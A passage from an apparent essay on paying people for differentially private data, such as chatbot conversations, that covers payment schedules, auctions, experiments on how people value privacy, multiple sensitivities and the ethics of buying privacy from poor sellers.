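Ironing appears on a price list only as a kink. The company starts by paying 72 cents per unit of ε, and the rate falls steadily to 56 cents at ε = 1/3. There it drops at once to 33 cents, then falls steadily to zero at ε = 1. Everyone whose sensitivity is between 33 and 56 cents stops at ε = 1/3.

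This schedule gives the company a net gain of 2.9 cents per person. A company that assumed sensitivities were evenly spread would gain 1.7 cents, because it would buy nothing from the 90% of people whose sensitivity is above 50 cents.

When a buyer works from a list of actual reports, virtual costs are usually irregular, meaning they don't always rise with cost. *Prior-free Data Acquisition for Accurate Statistical Estimation* gives the example of three people with costs of 1, 10 and 11. Buying from the second person raises the first person's rent by 9, so the second person's virtual cost is 19. Buying from the third raises the rent of the first two by 1 each, so the third person's virtual cost is 13. Ironing averages the two, giving both people a virtual cost of 16. The paper works out the best purchasing rule for any such list without assuming regularity.

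### Learning prices from earlier sellers

Ghosh and Roth's auctions don't require the buyer to know the distribution of sensitivities, because the report of the next person in line sets the price, but every seller then has the same ε. A buyer who wants ε to vary with sensitivity can estimate the distribution from sellers' reports as they come in.

*Prior-free Data Acquisition for Accurate Statistical Estimation* describes how to buy survey data without knowing this distribution. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each reports what taking part would cost them. The buyer treats the costs reported by earlier people as if they were the whole population, irons them, and uses the result to set the new person's chance of selling and payment. Someone whose cost falls between two earlier reports gets the terms for the higher one. The buyer spends more of its budget in the early rounds.

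Each person's report affects only the terms offered to later people, so nobody gains by lying. The paper proves that the variance of the result stays within a constant factor of what a buyer who knew all the costs from the start could achieve. This guarantee applies to a setting where the data are verifiable, and where costs have an upper limit and represent effort, such as logging workouts, rather than lost privacy.

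The proof also requires that each person appears only once, but a chatbot company deals with the same users every day. Suppose Dora faces the earlier schedule ε = 1 − c in a first purchase, and the company then uses her report to set her terms in a second:

- If she honestly reports 20 cents, she keeps 32 cents from the first purchase. In the second, the company knows her sensitivity and pays her exactly 16 cents for an ε of 0.8, which leaves her nothing.
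- If she claims 40 cents, she keeps 30 cents from the first purchase. In the second, the company pays her 24 cents for an ε of 0.6, which costs her 12. She keeps 42 cents in total.

The company can avoid this by never using a person's own reports to set that person's terms. *Learn then Decide* (2025) applies the idea to the opposite problem, in which a data seller doesn't know what buyers would pay. The seller first runs an auction in which the price it offers each buyer depends only on the other buyers' bids. It then posts the highest of those prices as a take-it-or-leave-it offer to later buyers.

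Even so, Dora's report slightly changes the prices that other people see, and this may reveal something about her. The company could add noise to its prices, but *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) proves a limit on that approach for a middleman who sets one price between a seller and a buyer without knowing either's valuation. For any differentially private method and any number of past trades, there are distributions of valuations for which the middleman will miss the best price by a noticeable margin. The proof sets up many possible distributions, each with a different best price, and in each of them any price far from the best one loses too much. N past trades can change the probability of choosing a price by a factor of at most e^(εN). If there are many more candidate prices than that, the method must choose some of them only rarely.

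The result matters more for a marketplace that matches people who sell conversations with several AI companies than for a company that buys data for its own use. The company has an easier task because it knows what the data is worth to it. If its price is a cent too high, it overpays by a cent per unit.

### Auctions designed by a neural network

*Privacy as Commodity* replaces the formulas with a neural network, MFG-RegretNet, that takes in the participants' bids and the average bid and sets each person's ε and payment. The researchers train it on simulated bids. For each bidder, training searches in 25 steps for the most profitable false bid and penalises the network for any gain from it. It also penalises payments that don't cover a person's privacy loss.

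Honesty is therefore only approximately the best choice. The payment grows with the bid, so only the penalty keeps people from exaggerating. The scheme also depends on the distribution more than it appears to, because the researchers have to assume one to generate the training bids. They used artificial distributions, such as sensitivities spread evenly from 0 to 1. With Fallah and colleagues' safer payment rule, a wrong guess about the distribution costs the buyer money but leaves people honest. With a trained network, a wrong guess can also give people a reason to lie, because the training tested lies only against the kind of bids it simulated.

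The experiments simulated federated learning, mostly with 100 participants. One of the comparison methods is the same rule as Ghosh and Roth's FairQuery. With a budget of 50 per round, the results were:

| Method | Total paid | What participants keep after their privacy loss | Accuracy on handwritten digits | Accuracy on small photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFG-RegretNet | 50.0 | 37.2 | 92.4% | 36.0% |
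| FairQuery's rule | 8.2 | 4.1 | 92.6% | 36.8% |
| Training without noise | – | – | 92.6% | 36.7% |

The paper counts high payments as a success because it judges the auctions from the participants' side. For the buyer, the learned auction costs six times as much and produces a model that is no better. Training without any noise doesn't improve the model either, so these tests can't show whether an auction buys ε wisely. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. In one table, the learned auction pays out its full budget of 50 but uses only 84% of it.

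The learned auction is faster, taking 1.5 milliseconds per round for up to 100 participants. But the older rules needed only about 0.15 seconds for 500, so speed is hardly a reason to give up exact honesty. The researchers also treat each of 200 training rounds as a separate sale, although they estimate that a participant's total ε could reach 100.

### One rising price

A simpler method that doesn't need the distribution is to announce a price, raise it step by step, and let people decide at each step how much to sell. Han, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose this for data deletion in *The Price of Ignorance*. In their scenario, a mobile network operator has trained a language model on its users' data, and the users have the right to get that data deleted. Deletion forces the operator to retrain, so it pays users to leave their data in. It raises the price until it has as much data as it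 wants or until more data is no longer worth the price.

A user has 6,000 units of data and values the privacy gained by withdrawing x of them at λ × ln(x + 1). The operator never learns λ, which measures how much the user cares about privacy. At λ = 10, the user contributes 1,001 units when the price is 0.002 per unit and 4,001 when it is 0.005.

Han and colleagues tested the scheme only in simulations. With ten users per group and 5,000 random groups, total welfare was 1,977, compared with 1,968 for personalised prices based on complete knowledge of every user. When users offered more data than the operator wanted, the scheme achieved 61% of the welfare of personalised prices, because the operator could not tell whose data to turn down.

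The first result is weaker evidence than it looks. Prices seem to matter little in this model, because welfare under personalised prices fell by only about 8% even when the operator's estimates of users' preferences were typically off by several times the true values. Welfare also adds up the operator's and the users' gains, so payments between them cancel out and it doesn't measure how much the operator has to pay.

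The scheme also depends on users selling as soon as a price is acceptable. Suppose the price rises in steps of 0.001 and stops at 0.008. The user with λ = 10 sells 4,751 units along the way and receives 17.9 for a privacy loss of 15.7. If the user instead waits and sells all 4,751 units at the last price, the payment is 38.0 and the gain rises from 2.2 to 22.3. But the operator may stop before a waiting user has sold anything. Han and colleagues assume that users know only the current price and their own past sales. They prove that users who knew everything would each sell in a single round, and they point out that people who take part in several such purchases can learn where the price usually stops. The operator could remove the reason to wait by paying everyone the final price for all their data, but it would then pay this user 38.0 instead of 17.9.

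Han and colleagues' operator buys units of data and sets no limit on what the model can reveal. For people to sell ε in the same way, their costs would have to rise faster than ε. Under the linear model, Dora would sell nothing until the price reached 20 cents per unit, and then as much as the buyer would take. Under the exponential formula, she would sell an ε of ln(p/c) at a price of p, where c is her sensitivity. At 40 cents she would sell 0.69, and someone with a sensitivity of 35 cents would sell 0.13.

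## Whether a person has one stable price for privacy

Every scheme so far assumes that each person has a fixed privacy sensitivity c. A truthful payment schedule gets people to report the figure they have in mind. But experiments on what people charge for their data suggest that this figure often depends on how the buyer asks, in which case even an honest report reflects the question as well as the person.

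### How the question changes the price

Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, ran a field experiment at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. They gave 349 women a gift card for completing a short survey. In four of the five groups, each woman could leave with either of the same two cards: a $10 card that nobody could link to her name, or a $12 card whose purchases the researchers could trace to her. Only the presentation differed:

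| What the researchers did | Share who left with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Gave her the anonymous card and offered a swap | 52.1% |
| Let her choose, describing the anonymous card first | 42.2% |
| Let her choose, describing the traceable card first | 26.7% |
| Gave her the traceable card and offered a swap | 9.7% |

A woman should take the anonymous $10 card in every group if she values anonymity at more than $2, and in no group otherwise. Suppose anonymity was worth $2 to those who took the $10 card and nothing to the others. Its average value is then $1.04 among women who started with privacy and 19 cents among those who started without it, a ratio of 5.47. The average ratio for ordinary private goods is 2.92. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because 95.7% of the fifth group took the anonymous card when it was also the more valuable one. The experiment covered only women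 and small purchases, but Acquisti and colleagues report similar results from their surveys of other groups.

A company that makes data sharing the default, as Muse Code does for its subscribers, will find lower privacy sensitivities than one that makes privacy the default and offers people money to share, even if both ask the same people.

The price list people see can also change how much they ask for. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked 5,028 Facebook users in the US what they would charge for their posts, likes, friends list and other data, using a method that makes an honest price the best answer. Some participants saw a list of prices from $0 to $50 and others a list from $50 to $100, and everyone could then type in their own figure. The lower list cut the prices people asked by 37–53%, but it also raised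 the share who named an extremely high price or refused to sell from 15.5% to 21.2%. Sharing by default cut prices by 14–22%, compared with asking people to opt in.

Such a shift can greatly change the results of a payment schedule. One example is the company that buys ε = 1 − 2c and pays 1/4 − c² dollars, where sensitivities are spread evenly up to $1. Suppose its price list leads everyone to state half the figure they would settle on after careful thought. Someone whose considered figure is 40 cents would state 20 cents and sell an ε of 0.6 for 21 cents, though by the considered figure that privacy loss costs them 24 cents. The company would get twice as much ε as it would otherwise, at the same average price per unit, and two thirds of the people would have been better off refusing.

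The schedule is still truthful, since nobody gains by misstating the figure they have in mind. The participation constraint also appears to hold, because nobody feels worse off at the time of the sale. The company can't correct the figures because, as Lin and Strulov-Shlain point out, neither the researcher nor the seller can observe what the price would be if its presentation had no influence.

### Small rewards and strong concerns

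In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (2026), Athey, Catalini and colleagues studied the introduction of a digital wallet to thousands of MIT students, an experiment they first described in 2017. They asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some a free pizza in return, which sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy. Students also tended to pick whichever wallets appeared first on the list, often against their stated privacy preferences, and more information about the privacy trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to those preferences.

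These results make it risky to treat a low price as proof that the seller doesn't care about privacy. A low price can still be reasonable. A friend's email address may be worth little more than a slice of pizza to the student who hands it over, and the harm in this case falls on the friend.

People's views of chatbot conversations show a similar gap. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 13% legal questions. On average, they rejected giving a chatbot access to their search history, email or devices in return for a subscription worth $200 a month.

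Tran and colleagues also showed each person 30 scenarios in which someone used their ChatGPT conversations. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details made people more comfortable. Their comfort did not detectably depend on whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company, or on the purpose, even when it was training future AI models. But these were ratings of imaginary situations, and the people in the mall behaved differently depending on details that a rating would miss.

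Some people sell their conversations. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses ChatGPT and Gemini histories, including chats about finance and health, that people agreed to share for payment through the data company Measure Protocol. But nobody seems to have run an experiment in which people price their conversations at several levels of ε, so the distribution of c for chatbot data, which the payment schedule depends on, is still unknown.

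### Dislike of exposure and fear of its consequences

In the standard model, c is the harm a person expects from what others might do with the published result. People may also dislike being observed even if it has no consequences. In *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, Lin (2021) calls the fear of consequences instrumental and the dislike of being observed intrinsic, and measures them separately.

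The experiment began as an ordinary market survey, asking for facts such as age, income and number of children. Lin then asked participants whether they would share each answer with a maker of smartwatches. This order let Lin see the data of people who refused to share. One group's reward depended only on how many answers they shared, with each answer adding one percentage point to their chance of winning a gift card. In the other group, the reward was larger for people whose answers marked them as likely customers, with high incomes and plans to buy a digital device. People in the second group therefore had a financial reason to hide some facts, and the difference between the groups measures its effect.

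In an analysis of 2,583 people, 36% shared their income and 50% their gender without payment. With a payment worth about 33 cents per answer, 56% and 70% did. Depending on the question, the average price people put on their intrinsic dislike of sharing ranged from 14 cents to $2.37 per answer, and the most reluctant 5% wanted at least $2.19 to $5.08. A firm that wanted representative data might have to pay $29.72 for one person's full profile.

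Two of the results support the standard model. The ranking of questions by sensitivity hardly changed when Lin introduced payment, so people's preferences weren't arbitrary. And when the experiment explained in plain language how the firm would use the data, people's estimates of the consequences were roughly right.

The intrinsic part is harder to fit into the model because it may not shrink with ε. Someone who dislikes the thought of a company holding their chats may dislike it just as much at ε = 0.1 as at ε = 1. Their cost is then a fixed amount plus c × ε. Under the schedule ε = 1 − c, a person gains (1 − c)²/2 dollars before counting any fixed dislike, so a fixed dislike worth 14 cents would drive away everyone with a sensitivity above 47 cents. A buyer facing a fixed dislike should buy more ε from fewer people, as under local privacy.

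*Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* reports an experiment in which people's willingness to share, and the prices they asked, changed when the buyer could resell the data. These results challenge models that treat privacy purely as secrecy. A guarantee about ε limits what a result reveals, but does not restrict who may profit from it.

### Whether people can read ε

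Even a person with a stable sensitivity needs to understand the numbers in a menu of privacy losses to use it. Rachel Cummings, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Elissa Redmiles surveyed 2,424 people in 2021 and found that they cared about the kinds of leak that differential privacy prevents, and were more willing to share data when such leaks were less likely. But companies' and the press's descriptions of differential privacy raised expectations haphazardly, and some of those expectations were wrong for the system described. For example, a description may lead people to think that the company itself can't see their data, which is true under local privacy but false under central privacy.

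Those descriptions mostly left out ε. In 2023, Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues tested three ways to explain it on 963 people. Two used odds, in words or pictures, showing how many of 100 possible results would lead someone to believe a certain thing about a person who took part, and how many would if that person didn't. The third showed examples of the noisy results. The explanations with odds worked better than the examples and better than a standard description without ε. People who received information about ε were also more willing to share, and their willingness fell as the protection weakened, as the payment schedule requires.

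In a less encouraging 2022 study, Daniel Franzen and colleagues tested numerical risk notices, modelled on those in medicine, with 343 people. The notices conveyed the facts about as well as ordinary descriptions in words, but left people less confident that they had understood. People who were bad with numbers tended to overestimate their understanding with several of the new notices and with the ordinary description.

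A buyer could add such odds to the menu from the schedule ε = 1 − c. The last three columns show the highest chance that an insurer could assign to an illness after seeing the result, for three chances that it might have assumed beforehand:

| Privacy loss ε | Payment | If it assumed 1% | If it assumed 10% | If it assumed 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 cents | 1.1% | 10.9% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 21.9 cents | 1.3% | 12.5% | 56% |
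| 0.5 | 37.5 cents | 1.6% | 15.5% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 48 cents | 2.2% | 19.8% | 69% |
| 1 | 50 cents | 2.7% | 23.2% | 73% |

The same sale looks harmless in the third column and serious in the fifth. A buyer who chooses which column to print can probably influence the price, much as a low price list does, so someone else should choose it.

These figures are also worst cases. The result may lower the insurer's estimate instead, so ε gives a range of possible outcomes, not a single probability. That uncertainty may matter to people selling their data. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, let 610 people choose between a standard shopping assistant and a personalised one that earned them more but required personal data. The data might leak to a seller, who would make them a worse offer. In a comparison group, a lottery imposed the same financial loss without any leak.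 When people knew that the risk was 30%, about half chose the personalised assistant in both cases. When they knew only that the risk was between 10% and 50%, significantly fewer chose it if the loss came from a leak than if it came from the lottery.

The experiment didn't involve differential privacy, and Erlei and colleagues cite earlier studies in which vagueness made people less careful with their data. But if their own result carries over to ε, a buyer has to pay extra because the guarantee is vague. On average, participants also offered more for a label that would reveal whether a system kept data safe than the label was worth in expected earnings. A company that lets outsiders verify its ε might therefore pay less for data.

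### When one person has several sensitivities

A person may charge little for chats about code and a lot for chats about health. With two kinds of data, there may be no single most sensitive person. The payment rule can't handle this, because it starts from the most sensitive person and works down, paying each person enough extra to keep them from claiming to be more sensitive than they are.

Suppose Iris would need $1 per unit of ε for her coding chats and $4 for her health chats. Jonas works on a client's secret product and would need $3 for coding and $2 for health. The company considers two bundles:

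| Bundle | Cost to Iris | Cost to Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly code: ε of 0.5 for coding, 0.1 for health | $0.90 | $1.70 |
| Mostly health: ε of 0.1 for coding, 0.5 for health | $2.10 | $1.30 |

Who must receive a rent depends on what the company buys:

- If it buys mostly code from both, it has to pay $1.70 to each, and Iris keeps 80 cents.
- If it buys mostly health from both, it has to pay $2.10 to each, and Jonas keeps 80 cents.
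- If it buys mostly code from Iris and mostly health from Jonas, it can pay them exactly $0.90 and $1.30. Neither wants the other's contract, so neither receives a rent.
- If it buys mostly health from Iris and mostly code from Jonas, no payments work. To be honest, Iris would have to keep at least 80 cents more than Jonas, and Jonas at least 80 cents more than Iris.

When a single number describes each person's privacy cost, the buyer knows in advance that people will be tempted to exaggerate it. With more than one number, the way people are tempted to misreport depends on the payment schedule, and the best schedule depends on the rents, meaning what people are paid beyond their privacy costs.

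The company can check every case when there are only two people, but a whole population has many combinations of health and coding sensitivity. There are many paths from one combination to another, and the rents must add up to the same total along each path. The company therefore can't set its purchases of health and coding data independently. If it reduces a person's coding ε by 0.1 for every extra dollar of health sensitivity, it must also reduce their health ε by 0.1 for every extra dollar of coding sensitivity, or some people will gain by lying.

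The simplest solution is to run a separate schedule for each kind of data. People then have no reason to misreport their sensitivity on either schedule, provided that their costs for the two kinds add up and the company can tell the two kinds of chat apart. But the company can gain more by pricing the two kinds together. Suppose it values an ε of 1 at $1 for each kind, and people's two sensitivities are independent and spread evenly up to $1. With separate offers, its best price is 50 cents for each kind, for an average gain of 50 cents per person. If it instead offers $1.18 for both kinds together and nothing for one alone, it gains 54 cents. With the best menu, adapted from a known result about a seller with two goods, it pays 33 cents for either kind alone and $1.14 for both, and gains 55 cents.

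No virtual cost formula produces that menu, and economists have no general method for finding the best menu, which for some distributions has infinitely many items. Under the better menu, people may also sell data they would otherwise have kept. Someone with sensitivities of 20 cents for code and 75 cents for health would sell only the code under separate offers, for a net gain of 30 cents. Under the best menu, this person would sell both, for a net gain of 19 cents.

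Fallah, Makhdoumi and colleagues, in *Bridging Central and Local Differential Privacy in Data Acquisition Mechanisms* (2022), solve a case with two sensitivities. People in their model mind what the company learns from the data it receives, which is the local loss, and what outsiders learn from the published estimate, which is the central loss. A person's cost is

c × ε_local + (1 − c) × ε_central,

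where c lies between 0 and 1. Someone who distrusts the company has a c near 1, and someone who trusts it has a c near 0.

The same cost equals ε_central + c × (ε_local − ε_central). Everyone therefore charges the same for the central loss, and people differ only in c, the price they charge for the gap between the two losses. The gap is never negative because the published estimate can't reveal more about a person than the data they sent. People can therefore be ranked by c alone again, and the earlier payment rule applies to the gap. For people to report c honestly, the gap must not grow as c rises.

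The company chooses the losses as if each unit of local loss cost ψ(c) and each unit of central loss cost 1 − ψ(c). If c is spread evenly, ψ(c) = 2c, and the second cost is negative for anyone with c above one half. If the company raises the central loss of a person with c = 0.8 by 0.1, it owes them 0.02 more in compensation. But the gap between their two losses shrinks, so others have less to gain by imitating them, and the rents the company expects to pay fall by 0.08. The company therefore saves money by letting outsiders learn more about the people who worry least about outsiders. Fallah and colleagues also prove that, when the noise follows a normal distribution, the company does best to add all of it to individual data and none to the final estimate, because noise in the data protects people from both the company and outsiders.

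The model covers differences in trust, but only because the two weights always add up to 1. It can't represent a hobbyist who minds neither loss or a patient who minds both. Iris and Jonas come close to fitting it, since each person's sensitivities add up to $5, but a company could still buy more health data than code, or the reverse. A third person who charged $1 for each kind would not fit.

If a buyer publishes a price list and lets people choose, nobody has to report their privacy sensitivities, however many they have, so nobody can misreport them. The rising price that Han and colleagues propose for keeping data in a trained model works this way. Their users differ in how much they value privacy, in how quickly that value changes with the amount of data, and in how much they mind a less accurate model, and the operator never learns any of this. The buyer will pay more than it would under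 the best schedule, but it avoids relying on a formula that doesn't fit the population.

### What c measures when people need money

Privacy sensitivity is measured in money, so it depends on how much a person values money as well as how much they mind a disclosure. Suppose Mara and Noor would be equally distressed by a disclosure, but Mara is poor and an extra dollar is worth four times as much to her. If Noor's sensitivity is 80 cents, Mara's is 20 cents. Under the schedule ε = 1 − c, the company buys an ε of 0.8 from Mara for 48 cents and an ε of 0.2 from Noor for 18 cents. Mara accepts four times as much distress as Noor because she needs the money more.

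This doesn't apply to every harm. If the danger is a $300 rise in an insurance premium, both women need the same sum to make up for it. Poverty lowers the price a person will accept for harms that money can't measure, such as humiliation, and for harms that come later, when the person needs cash now.

The evidence fits this pattern but doesn't prove the cause. Lin found that wealthier and better-educated people put a higher price on privacy for its own sake, and suggests that privacy may partly be a luxury good, but warns that these are only correlations. In Lin and Strulov-Shlain's experiment, the people who asked for less tended to be younger, poorer and less educated. They were also more easily swayed by defaults and price lists. If that holds for chatbot users, the cheapest schedule takes most of its ε from poor people. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with evenly spread sensitivities,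 the buyer bought only from the 116 least sensitive.

One argument for allowing such sales is that Mara, by her own figures, gains 32 cents after subtracting her privacy loss, while Noor gains 2. A ban would take that gain from Mara without necessarily protecting her, because companies already train, without paying, on the conversations of many users who don't opt out. The scheme also caps Mara's privacy loss, which current offers don't do. The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue more generally that people may sell whatever they may give away.

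The philosopher Debra Satz argues that a market is objectionable when sellers are desperate, when they poorly understand what they are selling, or when the trade seriously harms them or society. The first two conditions could easily apply here, since a person who needs cash today is in a weak position to refuse, and few people can judge a privacy loss. The trade could also harm others, because companies can use what poor sellers reveal to make inferences about other poor people, who receive nothing. A society in which people with money keep their privacy and others sell it may also be undesirable, even if every sale leaves the seller better off.

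A limit on ε partly addresses the objection. If the company may buy at most 0.2 from anyone, Mara and Noor both sell 0.2 for 18 cents, and Mara gives up a quarter as much privacy as before. If 20 cents per unit is her considered price, the limit cuts her net gain, after subtracting the value of the privacy she gives up, from 32 cents to 14. If the price list led her to lower her price from 60 cents, her original sale of 0.8 for 48 cents gave her no net gain, and the limit leaves her 6 cents ahead.
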